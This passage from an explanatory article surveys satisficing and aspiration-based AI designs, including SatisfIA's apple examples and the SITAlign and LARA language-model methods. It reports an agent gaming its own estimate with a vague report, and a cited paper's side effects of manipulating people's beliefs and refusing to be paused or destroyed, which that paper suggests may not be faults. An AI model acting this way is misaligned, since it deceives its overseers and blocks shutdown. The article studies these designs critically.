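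If it had thought the chance was only ½, its estimate would be 6, which is too low. It could then ask for a deliberately vague report on the machine. The report could be designed so that the agent puts the chance of success at ⅔ three times in four and at 0 otherwise, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½. The agent would have a 75% chance of raising its estimate to 8, which is acceptable, without making any paperclips.

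Armstrong warned that the design is highly unstable and will usually rewrite itself as something else. Any successor that keeps expected utility within the range is acceptable, even one with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Steering an average to a target

Aspiration-based designs also set a target for an average, but they add separate rules for choosing among the plans that meet it. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed several of these designs. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a quantity, such as a number of apples, and a target that the expected total should equal.

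Quantilizing over complete plans quickly becomes impractical, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent might face. SatisfIA's algorithm makes one decision at a time. In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there before closing two times in three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. If its target is three apples, the algorithm works like this:

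1. The agent works backwards to find what each action can achieve on average. At the market it can expect anything from 3 to 6 apples, because it can toss a suitably weighted coin. Walking therefore allows 3 to 6, public transport allows 2 to 4, and staying at home allows only 0.
2. It gives each action the achievable target closest to its own. This is 3 for walking, 3 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.
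3. It chooses two candidate actions, one with a target of at least 3 and one with a target of at most 3, and randomises between them so that the average is 3. If an action's target is exactly 3, it can simply take that action.
4. It adjusts its target after seeing what happens. If it took public transport and arrived, its target of 3 was halfway between 2 and 4, so its new target is halfway between 3 and 6, which is 4.5. It tosses a fair coin to decide whether to buy three apples or six.

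If the agent takes public transport, it comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each with probability ⅓. If it walks, its target at the market is 3 and it buys exactly 3. Both plans average 3 apples, so the agent can use another criterion to choose between them. A preference for predictable results would make it walk. SatisfIA proved that the algorithm meets its target on average if the target is achievable at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct.

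Small changes in the algorithm can add needless randomness. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days, and wants one in total. The algorithm above would get it exactly one. SatisfIA describes what happens if the agent instead rescales its target for each action the same way it does between days. Its target of 1 is halfway between the fewest and the most apples it could end up with, so its target after each action is also halfway, which is 0.5 if it buys nothing and 1.5 if it buys an apple. To average 1, it chooses between the two at random with equal probability. The next day it wants another half an apple on average, so it chooses at random again. It ends up with zero, one or two apples, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼.

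An agent can meet a target on average even when every possible outcome is disastrous. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could do this by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities chosen so that the expected temperature is right. Choosing intermediate actions at each step makes this less likely, but the target still allows it.

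*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* lets the user set targets for several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for no more than €1 each. The user can also limit the probability of particular events, for example by requiring that the probability of an ice age be at most 0.1%. Such limits would fix the climate example, but they only cover dangers the user has thought of.

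SatisfIA hopes that general safety criteria will cover the rest. The criteria it has published are harder to design than they look. The project considered an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Two simple criteria were meant to stop it from doing anything extreme:

| What the agent tries to avoid | What it does |
|---|---|
| A remaining target near the limit of what it can achieve | Harvests six apples on each of the first two days |
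| A harvest near the daily limit | Does nothing for four days, then harvests two, six and six |
| Both, added together | Harvests six, four, two and one, and gets the last apple later in the week |

All three agents harvest the daily maximum at least once, although two apples a day would have been enough. SatisfIA attributes this to the criteria looking only one step ahead. One of its proposed replacements measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it tried, and steers the agent away from situations where it could cause great disorder. The project also advises against following any such criterion strictly, because an incomplete safety measure is itself an imperfect goal that the agent could over-optimise. It suggests that the agent choose partly at random, favouring actions that score well.

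Heitzig and his colleagues argue in *Non-maximizing policies* that choosing randomly among adequate actions is a safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Their argument holds only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, and the theorem on power-seeking gives some reason to doubt that they are.

The numerical tests so far measure computing time, not safety. To handle several targets, the algorithm first needs a set of reference policies that show what is achievable. The researchers generated random environments with two actions and two possible results at each step, and found that the number of rounds needed to find these policies grew roughly in proportion to the number of targets. They also have preliminary evidence that a learning agent could use the method with a single target. None of this shows how a capable agent would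 behave in a realistic setting. SatisfIA also leaves open how to stop an agent from getting another agent to do the maximising.

Heitzig's later work returns to a form of maximising. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system should favour actions that increase people's power, without always taking the one that scores highest. The paper tests this in small grid worlds, then lists some awkward side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to let them pause or destroy the system. It adds that these may not be faults, since the system does them only when they increase total human power, and it calls for independent researchers to try to make the approach fail. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists the same side effects.

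### Thresholds inside a language model

SatisfIA's designs need a decision procedure that people have written explicitly, which rules out a single large neural network. *Satisficing alignment* instead adds thresholds to an existing language model as it generates text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a minimum.

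A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be if it continued from each. It then computes a weight, λ, for harmlessness. If the answers would meet the threshold anyway, λ is 0. Otherwise λ rises, and tokens that lead to harmless answers become more likely. With one threshold, the probability of each token is proportional to

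(its original probability) × exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness)/β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. SITAlign doesn't retrain the model, so different users could set different thresholds. Finding the best λ at every token would take too long, so the method uses an approximate formula.

The researchers first checked that a threshold makes sense for harmlessness. They had a model answer each test prompt 20 times, scored the answers from −36 to 0 with a separate harmlessness model, and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or above to be harmless, so pushing scores much higher seemed unnecessary.

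They then tested SITAlign on three tasks with models of about seven billion parameters:

| Dataset | Model | Reward to maximise | Reward with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the unmodified model to measure the win-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the new answer was at least as good. The researchers set the thresholds so that SITAlign would reach a win-tie rate of 50% on the restricted reward. The main comparison was with MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. SITAlign improved on MOD's win-tie rate for helpfulness by 22.3% on the first task and about 10% on the second. As one would expect, MOD did better on the rewards that SITAlign only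 had to keep above a minimum. Raising the threshold for harmlessness or humour made answers less helpful and, beyond some point, hardly improved the restricted reward.

These results support the modest claim that a model can be more helpful if it doesn't have to be as harmless as possible. They are weaker evidence about safety, because GPT-4 both helped to choose the thresholds and judged the answers, and a 50% win-tie rate only measures the answers against those of the original model, which may not have been very safe.

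The threshold also applies to an average, so it has the same weakness as the expected-utility satisficer's. If one possible answer has a helpfulness of 10 and a harmlessness of −20, and another has 6 and −4, a threshold of −12 for each answer would allow only the second. A threshold of −12 on average allows the model to toss a coin between them, since (−20 − 4)/2 = −12, and the coin toss raises average helpfulness from 6 to 8. So the method can permit answers far below −12, even though the researchers chose that number by looking at individual answers. It also maximises helpfulness as far as the other terms allow. The paper leaves to future work whether satisficing reduces the over-optimisation of rewards.

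In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) set the weight, λ, once instead of recalculating it at every token. Their method, LARA, scores each answer by its reward minus λ times its harm score. An answer with a reward of 10 and a harm score of 5 beats one with a reward of 6 and a harm score of 1 only if λ is below 1. A small set of sample prompts is enough to find the λ that brings the average harm score down to a chosen limit, although the average may exceed that limit if real users ask different kinds of questions.

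LARA worked best with best-of-N, where it came close to methods that retrain the model. Chittepu and colleagues explain that λ has an exact meaning only when the method scores complete answers. For methods that steer one token at a time, λ is a reasonable rule of thumb without a guarantee, because nobody can work out every way an unfinished answer might continue.

LARA's limit is also an average, so several harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. Chittepu and colleagues mention their related method, RAD, which restricts the whole distribution of harm instead of the average. This is closer to Simon's demand that every possible outcome be good enough, but it requires retraining the model.
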